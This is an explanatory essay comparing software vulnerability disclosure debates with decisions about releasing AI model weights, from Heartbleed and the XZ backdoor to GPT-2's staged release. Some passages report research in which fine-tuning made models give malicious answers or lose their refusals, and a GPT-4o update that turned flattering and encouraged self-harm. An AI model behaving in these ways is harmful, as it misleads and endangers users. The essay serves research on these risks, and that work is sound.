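In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. The bug had therefore been in the code for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. VentureBeat reported that the search cost about $20,000.

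None of this evidence compares an open program with an otherwise identical closed one, which is the comparison Anderson wanted. The OpenBSD studies show that sustained inspection and repair can reduce the number of flaws left in a program, but not that publishing the code caused the inspection.

### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. Its heartbeat feature checks that a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. From 2012, OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send three letters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the three letters followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's encryption key.

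The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL was not subtle, and anyone could have read the faulty code. It still stayed in the released program for two years, until researchers at Google and at a Finnish security company found it independently in 2014. By then it had exposed up to half of all popular encrypted websites, according to Durumeric in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. OpenSSL had very many users but only a handful of developers, one of them full-time, and hardly anyone was doing the inspection that users relied on.

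The aftermath of Heartbleed is more encouraging for Linus's law. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), a case study of OpenSSL, reports that by the end of 2016 the number of code changes a month had tripled and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. It concludes that a short list of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody has put much effort into finding them. Linus's law thus failed with Heartbleed because too few people were inspecting the code. When more people did, public access to the code allowed them to find many vulnerabilities.

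The case of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most versions of Linux, is harder to classify. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Tan released versions containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings at the end of March, a few weeks after the first bad version appeared. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux systems but few ordinary users.

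Openness helped Freund, who could take the program apart without asking anyone's permission. It had also helped Tan, since maintainers who welcome strangers cannot easily tell a patient attacker from a volunteer. Freund was a database developer investigating a delay, not reviewing the code for security, and someone choosing a panel of security inspectors probably would not have picked him.

Tan had disguised the harmful program as data for testing the compression tools, and put part of the script that activated it only in the packaged releases, not in the public code. People who review source code seldom look inside data files, and they would learn little by reading them. They would also learn little by reading a model's weights, which consist entirely of numbers.

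### What outsiders learn from weights

Nobody can read the weights of a large model and pick out the ones that make it comply with a criminal's request. But people who run the model on their own machines can record the internal values it calculates as it produces an answer, and they can alter the weights and see how its behaviour changes. Interpretability research uses these internal values to try to explain why a model behaves as it does.

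Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release in 2025 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best hosted ones. One group, the company Goodfire, trained a second, simpler network to separate R1's internal activity into features that people could label, such as a pattern that appears when the model doubts its own reasoning. Nobody could build such a tool from R1's text alone, which is all that users of the hosted service see.

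Research on retraining shows fairly precisely what access to a model's weights adds. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used a retraining service that OpenAI sells, so they could discover the fault with only hosted access. They also produced the effect in a downloadable Qwen model. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues then compared the internal values of Qwen models before and after such retraining. They found one pattern associated with the malicious behaviour, and removing it greatly reduced that behaviour, even in models retrained on different material. OpenAI's researchers soon reported a related feature inside GPT-4o, which they could examine because they had its weights. A developer can therefore look for this kind of explanation without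 publishing the weights, but then only the developer and people it chooses can do so.

Casper and colleagues describe similar work on safeguards. Experiments have found that retraining sometimes removes a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless, though several of these experiments used hosted retraining services. Researchers have also tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving out whole fields of science seems to protect a model more durably than leaving out a narrow topic, and one attempt at filtering did little for gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model. These findings help people design the next model, so inspection can be valuable even when nobody can repair the copies already downloaded.

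Outsiders cannot answer every question about a model from its weights alone. Someone who finds that a model behaves strangely often wants to know which training examples caused this, and most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data. Casper and colleagues call for a science of managing open-weight models and conclude that it will need openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

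### What hosted and restricted access can give

People can also find faults in a model without having its weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues use the episode to show that a provider can withdraw a hosted model. It also fits Linus's law closely, because many people used the model, some of them recognised the fault, and OpenAI could fix it for everyone.

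Hosted access resembles the row of Anderson's table in which defenders tested with the source code and attackers search without it, because the provider's staff can use the weights and criminals cannot. The comparison is loose, since his formula assumes that someone fixes each fault completely as soon as it is found, which developers generally cannot do with models. It still shows the drawback of hosted access, which is that honest outsiders also lack the weights and so search as slowly as attackers do. Providers can slow these outsiders further. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to study their flaws, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings.

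A provider could instead give selected researchers deeper access, such as to a model's internal values or to a version without filters, under a contract and on the provider's own computers. The researchers could then do much of what Soligo and Turner's group did, without giving criminals anything to download. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which partial access serves as a trial period before a developer publishes the weights. Hall and colleagues warn that a model can still reveal its training data when outsiders get only part of its weights or only its answers.

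The choice between restricted and public access depends partly on whether a system benefits more from close inspection by a few people or from being open to many. OpenBSD improved under a small team that cared about security, while OpenSSL's enormous number of users did not keep it secure, which suggests that a modest number of well-equipped researchers could provide most of the benefit. The XZ backdoor suggests the opposite, because Freund found it by accident and a provider would have had no reason to invite him. Restricted access also lets a company decide who examines its own product. A government body or an independent institute could choose the researchers instead, which would partly answer that objection but still exclude someone like Freund.

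### Hall, Mundahl and Park's comparison

Hall and colleagues examine the analogy between security and AI more systematically than most, and they find three parallels. They use "transparency" to mean anything that helps outsiders understand a system, including but not limited to the release of weights.

Some systems are too complicated to describe completely, and security engineers cope by writing threat models. In its threat model, a clinic booking company might promise that a patient cannot open another patient's record, and say plainly that it cannot protect a clinic whose receptionist shares her password. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have done good work on what their methods guarantee, but less on what those methods don't guarantee. They would like anyone who thinks of a new danger to be able to look up whether the developer has covered it.

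Another parallel between computer security and AI is inspection by many people. Security benefited from it by developing customs that encourage inspection, as well as by making information public. Companies once commonly threatened people who reported flaws, but many now pay them. The American standards body NIST holds competitions for new encryption methods, and every entrant must publish its design so that outside experts can try to break it. Hall and colleagues think AI is at the earlier, hostile stage but could develop the same customs.

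Hall and colleagues also draw a parallel about people who cannot judge a system for themselves. Few customers understand how a bank encrypts their card numbers, just as few drivers can check the design of a bridge, so both depend on standards, testing and certification. People are in a similar position when an employer or a government uses an AI model to make decisions about them. Customers seldom demand transparency and companies have little reason to volunteer it, so Hall and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary.

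The provider of a hosted model can publish its threat model, protect researchers who test the service and submit to outside certification, all without letting anyone download the weights. The parallels therefore support openness in AI, but they do not by themselves establish the similarity step, which is about releasing models.

Hall and colleagues also list ways in which AI differs from security, most of which make inspection harder. An inspector may need to see a model's training data, which the developer may have no right to publish, and substituting artificial data carries its own risks. Models are also brittle. Protecting the privacy of their training data often makes them perform worse, and the adjustments can have unintended side effects. Security engineers face trade-offs too, mostly between privacy and speed, but Hall and colleagues suspect that those in AI are larger and perhaps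 different in kind.

Another difference is that people may game a developer's measures once they know them. For example, if a company published the measure its model uses to judge job applications, applicants might start tailoring their applications to it.

Finally, it is often unclear whom a fault in a model affects. A flaw in the booking software affects the company, the clinics and their patients, and the person who finds it knows whom to tell. But suppose a researcher finds that a model will recite private letters from its training data. She could tell the developer, the organisation that held the letters, or the people who wrote them. The developer may want her to keep quiet while it works on the problem, but the letter-writers may want to know immediately.

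## Publishing software vulnerabilities: full and coordinated disclosure

People in computer security have argued for more than thirty years about the same conflict, between a developer who wants time and people at risk who want to know. In the early years of networked computers, someone who found a vulnerability quietly told the vendor and waited. From 1988, many of these reports went through CERT (today CERT/CC), a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Schneier (2001), in his monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, recalled that CERT checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details only once a fix was available. Vendors could therefore ignore a report without fear of publication. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, or smeared them even when they had left out the details.

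Bugtraq, an email list started in 1993, gave frustrated researchers another outlet. They could post everything they knew about a vulnerability, and vendors, administrators, journalists and criminals would all read it on the same day. Until then, Schneier wrote, only well-connected researchers and hackers had such information.

Supporters of full disclosure claimed that it forced vendors to act, because press reports of a flaw made them hurry to announce a fix. They also claimed that it let users protect themselves before a patch existed, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. Rouse (2002), in *it's all about timing*, a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, quotes Timothy Miller, who looked after computers for a defence agency. Miller said that he had to know his exposures at all times, whether or not a fix existed, because lives could depend on his systems. He did not want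 to leave that risk to a vendor with an interest in keeping him ignorant. Rouse added that if one person can discover a vulnerability, so can another.

The movement insisted on detail as well as speed. Schneier explained that a vendor could deny a flaw was real if the researcher published only a vague warning, and could call it theoretical if she described it precisely but gave no code. Demonstration code also let outsiders check that a patch worked. Schneier cited Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical. Potential buyers then had to decide whether to trust Ferguson or Intel without being able to check either claim.

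### The window of exposure

Schneier had earlier given both sides of the debate a common measure. In Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, he pictured a graph of the danger that one vulnerability poses over time, and called the dangerous period the window of exposure. It has five phases:

1. The flaw exists, but nobody knows about it.
2. Someone discovers it. The risk may be enormous or nil, depending on who that is.
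3. Someone announces it, and the danger rises as more people learn of it.
4. Someone publishes an automatic tool that exploits it, and far more people become able to attack.
5. The vendor issues a patch, and the danger falls as people install it, though never quite to zero.

A fast vendor can reach the last phase before anyone announces the flaw, and a vendor that does not care may never reach it.

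Schneier thought everyone in the debate wanted the area under this curve to be as small as possible. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the curve low by limiting how many people know about the flaw. Advocates of full disclosure try to make it short by hurrying the patch, and accept a higher peak. Publication therefore makes people safer only if the time it saves outweighs the extra attacks while the flaw is open. Schneier had no figures for either quantity.

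In 2000 he agreed with the advocates of secrecy that full disclosure causes damage, in some cases more damage than good. But he denied that anyone could enforce secrecy, since a researcher who stays silent cannot stop someone else from publishing. He also thought that publication often failed to get systems fixed faster, because vendors ignored problems and administrators ignored patches. He expected both approaches to fail and recommended detecting attacks as they happened, a service that his own company sold.

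By November 2001 he was more confident, writing that full disclosure "helps much more than it hurts". He said that vendors that used to belittle vulnerabilities now fixed them as quickly as they could, and that far fewer flaws were turning up first among criminals. He was an experienced observer, but he offered no measurements to support this judgement.

### Culp's attack on "information anarchy"

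Schneier was replying to Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed the security profession for helping the people who wrote five recent worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. The worms had done billions of dollars of damage. Each exploited a vulnerability after someone had published step-by-step instructions for doing so, and some reused the published code and file names. Culp called publishing such instructions without regard for their use "information anarchy".

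He argued against each benefit that the movement claimed. Administrators do not need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, he wrote, just as people can take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He argued that publication also does not frighten users into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches that vendors issued for these flaws as much as a year before the worms spread. Finally, he said, if admitting to a flaw always led to attacks, vendors would find other ways to protect their customers.

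Culp wanted researchers to work privately with the vendor until a patch was ready and then publish which products the flaw affected, what damage it allowed and how users could protect themselves. He compared people who went further to someone shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that there really was a fire, because the flaws existed whether or not anyone mentioned them. He also pointed out that Culp never promised to fix privately reported flaws quickly.

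The copied file names in Culp's evidence show that published instructions reached the people who wrote the worms. But he admitted that skilled criminals could have written worms without them, so the evidence does not show how many of the five the instructions made possible. The patches had been out for months, so a rule that researchers must wait for a patch would not have stopped these worms. Culp's case is therefore that researchers should never publish working instructions, even after the patch. Schneier's point about vendors that call a flaw theoretical is a reply to that argument.

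Large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Within weeks Microsoft announced that it would write a standard for reporting and handling vulnerabilities. The plan drew both criticism and praise, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001).

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

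Culp and Schneier agreed that a researcher should tell the vendor about a vulnerability first, but they disagreed about who should decide when to publish it. Under Culp's approach, the researcher waits until the patch is complete, so a slow vendor can delay publication indefinitely. Schneier wanted the researcher to tell the vendor that she would publish in a few weeks, and then do so.

Most of the profession settled on coordinated disclosure, which follows Schneier on this point. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a set time. People long called this "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible, and Microsoft switched to "coordinated" in 2010. Hall and colleagues describe both steps as best practice, the private report because it allows a fix before the flaw is widely known, and the eventual publication because everyone affected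 should learn of it. They add that the right delay depends on the case and that specialists still argue about it.

CERT/CC gives vendors 45 days before it publishes a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. It may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if a repair requires changing a technical standard. The period was already 45 days when Schneier wrote about it in 2001. CERT also passed the information immediately to paying subscribers then, and he warned that a privileged group of insiders creates its own problems.

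Google's Project Zero, which has searched other companies' software for flaws since 2014, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details, and may add 14 days if the vendor is about to release a patch. Since 2021, if the vendor meets the deadline, the team has held back the technical details for 30 days after the patch is released, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. The announcement contains no technical details and is meant to warn companies that build the product into their own, so that they can prepare their own updates.

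Schneier's rule was that the researcher should publish on time, but he thought it wrong to publish a flaw in a critical system, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix it and attacks would do serious harm. A deadline is useful because it makes someone produce a patch. If no patch is possible, publication mainly informs attackers.

### Arora, Telang and Xu's model of the best delay

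*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long to delay disclosure as a decision for a social planner, an imaginary official who wants the best result for vendors and users together. After someone honest reports a flaw, the planner announces that the details will become public after a time T, and the vendor then chooses a time τ at which to release its patch.

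Two costs depend on these choices. The vendor's cost of producing the patch, C(τ), is higher if the vendor hurries, since programmers have to drop other work. Customers also expect a loss from attacks, L(τ,T). Before T, they suffer only if attackers have found the flaw independently. After T every attacker knows about it, and customers remain exposed until the patch arrives. The planner wants to minimise the sum

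C(τ) + L(τ,T)

but the vendor minimises

C(τ) + λL(τ,T)

where λ is the share of customers' losses that the vendor itself bears, for example through lost sales. Because λ is less than 1, the vendor saves the full cost of haste by delaying but pays only part of the damage. Left alone, it therefore releases the patch later than is best for everyone.

A simplified version with invented figures shows why the planner should choose neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy. Suppose a patch costs the vendor £1 million divided by the number of weeks it takes, so a ten-week patch costs £100,000. Customers lose £100,000 for each week that attackers know about the flaw and there is no patch, and the vendor bears a tenth of that loss. While the flaw is secret, attackers have a 0.4 per cent chance each week of finding it themselves, or about 19 per cent a year.

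| Details become public after | Vendor releases patch after | Vendor's cost (£000) | Customers' expected loss (£000) | Total (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 10 weeks | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 100 | 603 | 703 |
| 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 77 | 33 | 110 |
| 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 50 | 78 | 128 |
| Never | 30 weeks | 33 | 173 | 206 |

With immediate publication, the vendor works as fast as it ever will, but customers are still exposed to every attacker for ten weeks. With no deadline, the vendor takes thirty weeks, which gives attackers more time to find the flaw on their own. A deadline of 13 or 14 weeks is cheapest. The vendor would like to take longer, but missing the deadline would expose its customers to every attacker, and it bears a tenth of their losses, which is enough to make it finish on the day. Arora, Telang and Xu likewise find that the patch sometimes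 arrives exactly when disclosure is due.

Shortening the disclosure deadline speeds up the patch only up to a point. In the example, the vendor cannot profitably finish it in less than ten weeks, so a four-week deadline would leave the flaw public and unpatched for six weeks. The best deadline also depends on how easily attackers can find the flaw themselves. If their chance of finding it were about 6 per cent a year, the best deadline would be about 21 weeks.

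Arora, Telang and Xu extended the model so that the vendor also chooses the quality of its patch, and more users install a good one. A longer delay did not always produce a better patch, although vendors often say that they need more time to get a patch right. They then allowed some users to protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off a feature. Publication then does less harm, so the planner sets a shorter deadline and puts more pressure on the vendor. But total costs can rise, because users who have a workaround impose a cost on those who do not. Miller at his defence agency could have acted on an early warning, but it would have exposed a clinic with no technical staff.

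The model assumes a planner who knows these costs and a vendor who believes the deadline. CERT/CC knows neither the cost of a patch nor λ, and applies one default period to every vendor. The reasoning still supports a fixed date over an open-ended wait, because any vendor that does not bear the full loss has a reason to delay. Commey (2026) has since applied the same structure to AI in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which compares the delay with a defender-first window, a period in which chosen defenders have an AI model before its public release. The time adversaries take to obtain a comparable model replaces the time they take to find the flaw.

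The attacker's ability to search plays a similar role in other models. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a hacker attacks users who have not installed an update, and releasing the update reveals the flaw. Disclosure can be the best policy in this model only when the hacker can easily search for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the vendor does not know of and so has not patched. If searching is difficult, the main effect of an update is to show the hacker where to look.

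### Patch speed and attacks in practice

Arora and Telang also collected data on both sides of this trade-off. With Krishnan and Yang, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they used records from CERT/CC and a commercial database to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after publication. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. This is much better evidence of pressure on vendors than Schneier's impressions, but it covers only how soon they patch particular flaws, and a vendor might patch faster without writing safer software.

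The results on attacks are less clear-cut. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that on average vulnerabilities attracted more attacks once they were both public and patched than while they were secret, or public without a patch. After accounting for the passage of time, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while patching a secret one caused a spike that gradually died away. Attackers seem to learn from patches, so releasing a patch partly discloses the flaw, even if the vendor explains nothing.

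A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws whose details were released in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. According to a Temple University summary of the study, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers concentrated it in a shorter, earlier period. How much harm this does depends on whether users are ready. An administrator who can patch within days may prefer a short burst of attacks, but one who patches twice a year will be unprotected throughout it.

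These studies support part of each side's case. Publication makes vendors respond faster, as Schneier said, but full disclosure also leads to earlier attacks, as Culp feared. None of the studies combines the two effects to measure whether users suffered less harm overall.

### Rescorla's challenge

Culp and Schneier both assumed that finding and fixing flaws is worth the trouble. In 2004 Rescorla asked what would happen if an honest researcher found a bug and told nobody. The bug would cause no intrusions until attackers found it themselves or an honest person published it. If attackers would never have found it, publishing it does harm, because users who have not installed the patch are open to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

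He expressed this as a comparison of costs. Suppose that attackers find the flaw first. They exploit it privately for a while, at a cost P, until someone notices. It then becomes public, and attackers exploit the remaining unpatched systems, at a cost U. If instead the researcher publishes it with a patch, users avoid the private phase but still suffer the public one, so the cost is U. If she stays silent, and r is the probability that attackers will ever find the flaw, the expected cost is r(P + U). Publication pays only if

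r > U / (P + U)

r has to be more than one half if private exploitation does as much harm as the public phase, and more than nine-tenths if it does only a ninth as much.

Rescorla thought that r was small, because programs contain very many bugs and people find few of them. He also could not show that removing bugs left noticeably fewer to find. In *Paper announcement* (2004), a post to Bugtraq, he concluded that without such an improvement there was no reason to believe that disclosing bugs reduced the overall cost of intrusions. He left aside the claim that embarrassment makes vendors write safer products, but he found no good data for it and some anecdotes against it.

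Objections came quickly, and most concerned r, the rate at which bugs are independently rediscovered. Cramer (2004), in *Re: Paper announcement*, criticised Rescorla for deriving a rate close to zero merely from the large number of bugs and the small number found. Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that, in his long experience, he and others tended to find the same bugs. If so, some bugs would be much easier to find than others, and honest researchers would find the ones that attackers were about to find. Rescorla granted that independent rediscovery was an open question that too few people had studied.

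Another of Rescorla's correspondents disputed the estimate of P. Rescorla had assumed that in the private phase a small group would break into computers by hand. But if the group released a worm, it could spread through systems whose owners had no patch, no workaround and no idea what was wrong. One such worm might do more damage than many public phases, and a larger P lowers the value of r at which publication is worthwhile.

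### How often others find the same flaw

Researchers produced proper estimates of rediscovery only in 2017, and the estimates disagreed. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained records of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from a private group that found them and wrote exploits for them. On average, a flaw and its exploit remained usable for 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find and publish about 5.7 per cent of such a collection within a year. For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and looked for ones that two people had reported. They estimated a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent a year.

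Suppose that a program stays in use for ten years and the yearly rate of rediscovery is constant. At RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in that time is about 44 per cent. At the 15 to 20 per cent reported by Herr, Schneier and Morris, it is between 80 and 89 per cent. If private exploitation does as much harm as the public phase, Rescorla's inequality favours silence at the RAND rate and publication at the higher rates.

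Both estimates may be right about the flaws they cover. RAND's flaws came from skilled people who wanted flaws that would last and had turned each one into a working exploit. The browser and phone flaws came from programs that many researchers were searching at once, often with similar automated tools and for the same rewards. An attacker looking for an easy way in is probably more like the second group, while a government agency with a long-term collection is more like the first. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet about it, so the true rates are presumably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

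Measuring how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered tests Premise 1 of the argument for openness. Neither figure is close to 100 per cent a year, so determined attackers do not find every vulnerability on their own, and those they do find may take them several years. Even a low rate leaves a case for publication if the patch comes first and private exploitation does great harm. If AI models make vulnerabilities easier to find, the rate will rise and the best disclosure deadline will shorten.

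### Publishing the tools

Security professionals found it harder to agree about publishing attack tools than about publishing flaws. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that examined a network for well-known weaknesses and listed what it found. Newspapers predicted a wave of break-ins, which did not come, and Farmer lost his job. Six years later, Schneier noted that companies were by then selling such scanners as ordinary products for administrators. He observed the same pattern with a program for breaking weak passwords, which its developers first offered as a hacker's tool and later sold for checking a company's own passwords. He thought the difference between an attack tool and a security product was sometimes only marketing.

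Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, goes further than SATAN because it contains working exploits for known vulnerabilities, and a user can run any of them in the same way. Professional testers use it to show a client that a machine is open to attack and to check that a patch has worked. Criminals can use it too. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and has kept a free version available.

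Schneier tried to distinguish demonstration code from tools that anyone can use. He defended writing and publishing demonstration code because it teaches people to design safer systems and stops vendors from denying a flaw. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. Yet he wrote that most tools have good and bad uses, and that when in doubt he would rather get information to people who need it, even if criminals get it too. Culp, by contrast, thought it better not to build a testing tool if its use could not be limited to legitimate administrators.

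Criminals can reuse published demonstration code, as happened with the Slammer worm in January 2003. David Litchfield, a British researcher, had found a flaw in Microsoft's database software and reported it privately. Microsoft issued a patch in July 2002, and Litchfield then presented demonstration code at a conference. Six months after the patch, somebody released Slammer, which infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Litchfield recognised parts of his code in the worm and said publicly that he was reconsidering whether to publish such code. He had followed the rules of coordinated disclosure, but the worm succeeded because so many owners had not installed the patch. His code probably saved the worm's author some work, though nobody knows whether the author could have written the worm without it.

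More recent evidence suggests that attackers watch for such code. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes researchers who set up honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. They saw attacks on one network-security product within six days of the publication of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an exploit. The short interval fits the studies of full disclosure, though the attackers could have worked from the patch instead of the published code.

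Releasing an exploit tool is closer to releasing a capability than publishing a flaw is, and Schneier's account of the fourth phase explains why. A person who reads a description of a flaw still has to understand it and write a working exploit, so the description mostly helps people who were already fairly capable. Once somebody has written a tool, people who don't understand the flaw can use it, and it can be copied for free. Premise 1 is therefore weaker for tools. Even if expert attackers would have written their own, the tool also reaches many people who would not have.

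When a researcher publishes a flaw, the vendor learns what to repair, and the repair can protect even users who have never heard of the flaw. By contrast, a scanner or a collection of exploits helps only defenders who run it and act on the results. A clinic without technical staff gains nothing directly from Metasploit but can still be attacked with it.

Tools of this kind still depend on known flaws. Like the ten-line script against the booking software, each exploit in Metasploit stops working on a system once its owner installs the patch. Metasploit's developers can also follow coordinated disclosure by adding each exploit only after the vendor's deadline has passed. Someone who releases a tool that finds new flaws by itself cannot do this, because they don't know in advance which flaws it will find or which vendors ought to get 45 or 90 days' notice.

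## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described its text generator GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. OpenAI had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and it could continue a few typed sentences for a page or more. On well-covered subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

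"Responsible disclosure" was the older name for coordinated disclosure, but OpenAI was not waiting for a patch when it withheld the full GPT-2 model. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and it hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first, while the field discussed what to do about such systems. It set no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

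OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. A version with 124 million weights came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, came out in November, 264 days after the announcement. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied GPT-2 under contract. According to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), these groups had to send the company any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could forbid publication on safety grounds.

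The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected within weeks that the comparison with disclosure did not work. EFF argued that no vendor could stop convincing fake news from being easy to produce, so OpenAI had nobody to tell first, and a waiting period would not reduce the risk. The public would have to learn to cope with such text, and secrecy would only delay that. EFF wanted OpenAI to give the full model at least to academic researchers, since a few journalists had already had access to it.

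EFF directed this argument at OpenAI, but the lack of a vendor is just as much a problem for people who wanted immediate release, since publishing a software flaw is useful mainly because somebody can then fix it.

### Replies from people who released similar models

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study how to detect them. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) takes its method from computer security, where specialists examine a threat from the attacker's point of view before choosing defences.

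Zellers defended sharing the model in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover could do little damage as it stood, because propaganda has to stay on message and someone would have to steer the model through each article. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford a larger model. He also argued that defenders needed the weights. With some further training, Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy, depending on the assumptions made about the adversary.

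Zellers's team was more cautious than these arguments suggest. It published the code and the smaller versions, but at first sent the largest only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them, after checking who they were. Zellers disliked that his team had made up these rules alone, and wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage "premature release of attacks without accompanied defenses". The team later released the largest version to everyone because several months had passed and other groups had published large models.

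Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that when his own team released CTRL, a slightly larger model, he accepted that such models were dangerous but treated this as a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, where researchers need access to tools to guard against their misuse. Salesforce consulted outside experts before the release and provided an email address for questions about the model.

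Socher's two positions need different evidence. A developer can release a harmless model without any theory of disclosure, but before releasing a dangerous one it has to show that defenders will gain more from it than attackers, which an analogy with security research does not show.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, set out to prove that the delay was futile. They had no experience with language models, but they trained one the same size as GPT-2 and matched its results on most of the standard tests they used. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimates that the computing, which Google provided, cost about $50,000. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

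Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that a researcher who finds a software flaw often waits only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI had already waited several months. A month is at the short end, since CERT/CC allows 45 days and Project Zero 90, but OpenAI's eventual delay of 264 days is long by any of these standards. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody was writing a patch for GPT-2. Without a patch to wait for, even a one-month delay is hard to justify.

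The replication was strong evidence that people outside the big laboratories could build such a model. It did not quite show what they could have done if nobody had published, because Gokaslan and Cohen adapted Grover's published code and reused most of its settings. Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

### What OpenAI reported about misuse

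When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched forums where people organise spam, disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but nobody writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage had prompted most of the talk, which had died down by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding.

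OpenAI's partners still found reasons to worry. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774-million version, released in August, and OpenAI cited the small increase after that as one reason for publishing the full weights.

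Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could no longer rely on "security through obscurity" because it had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the results.

OpenAI was still monitoring forums for misuse six months after the full release of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful misuse. Analysts who track state-backed hackers had also seen no change in the hackers' operations, and suggested that language models were not yet worth the investment. The paper added that more reliable models could change this.

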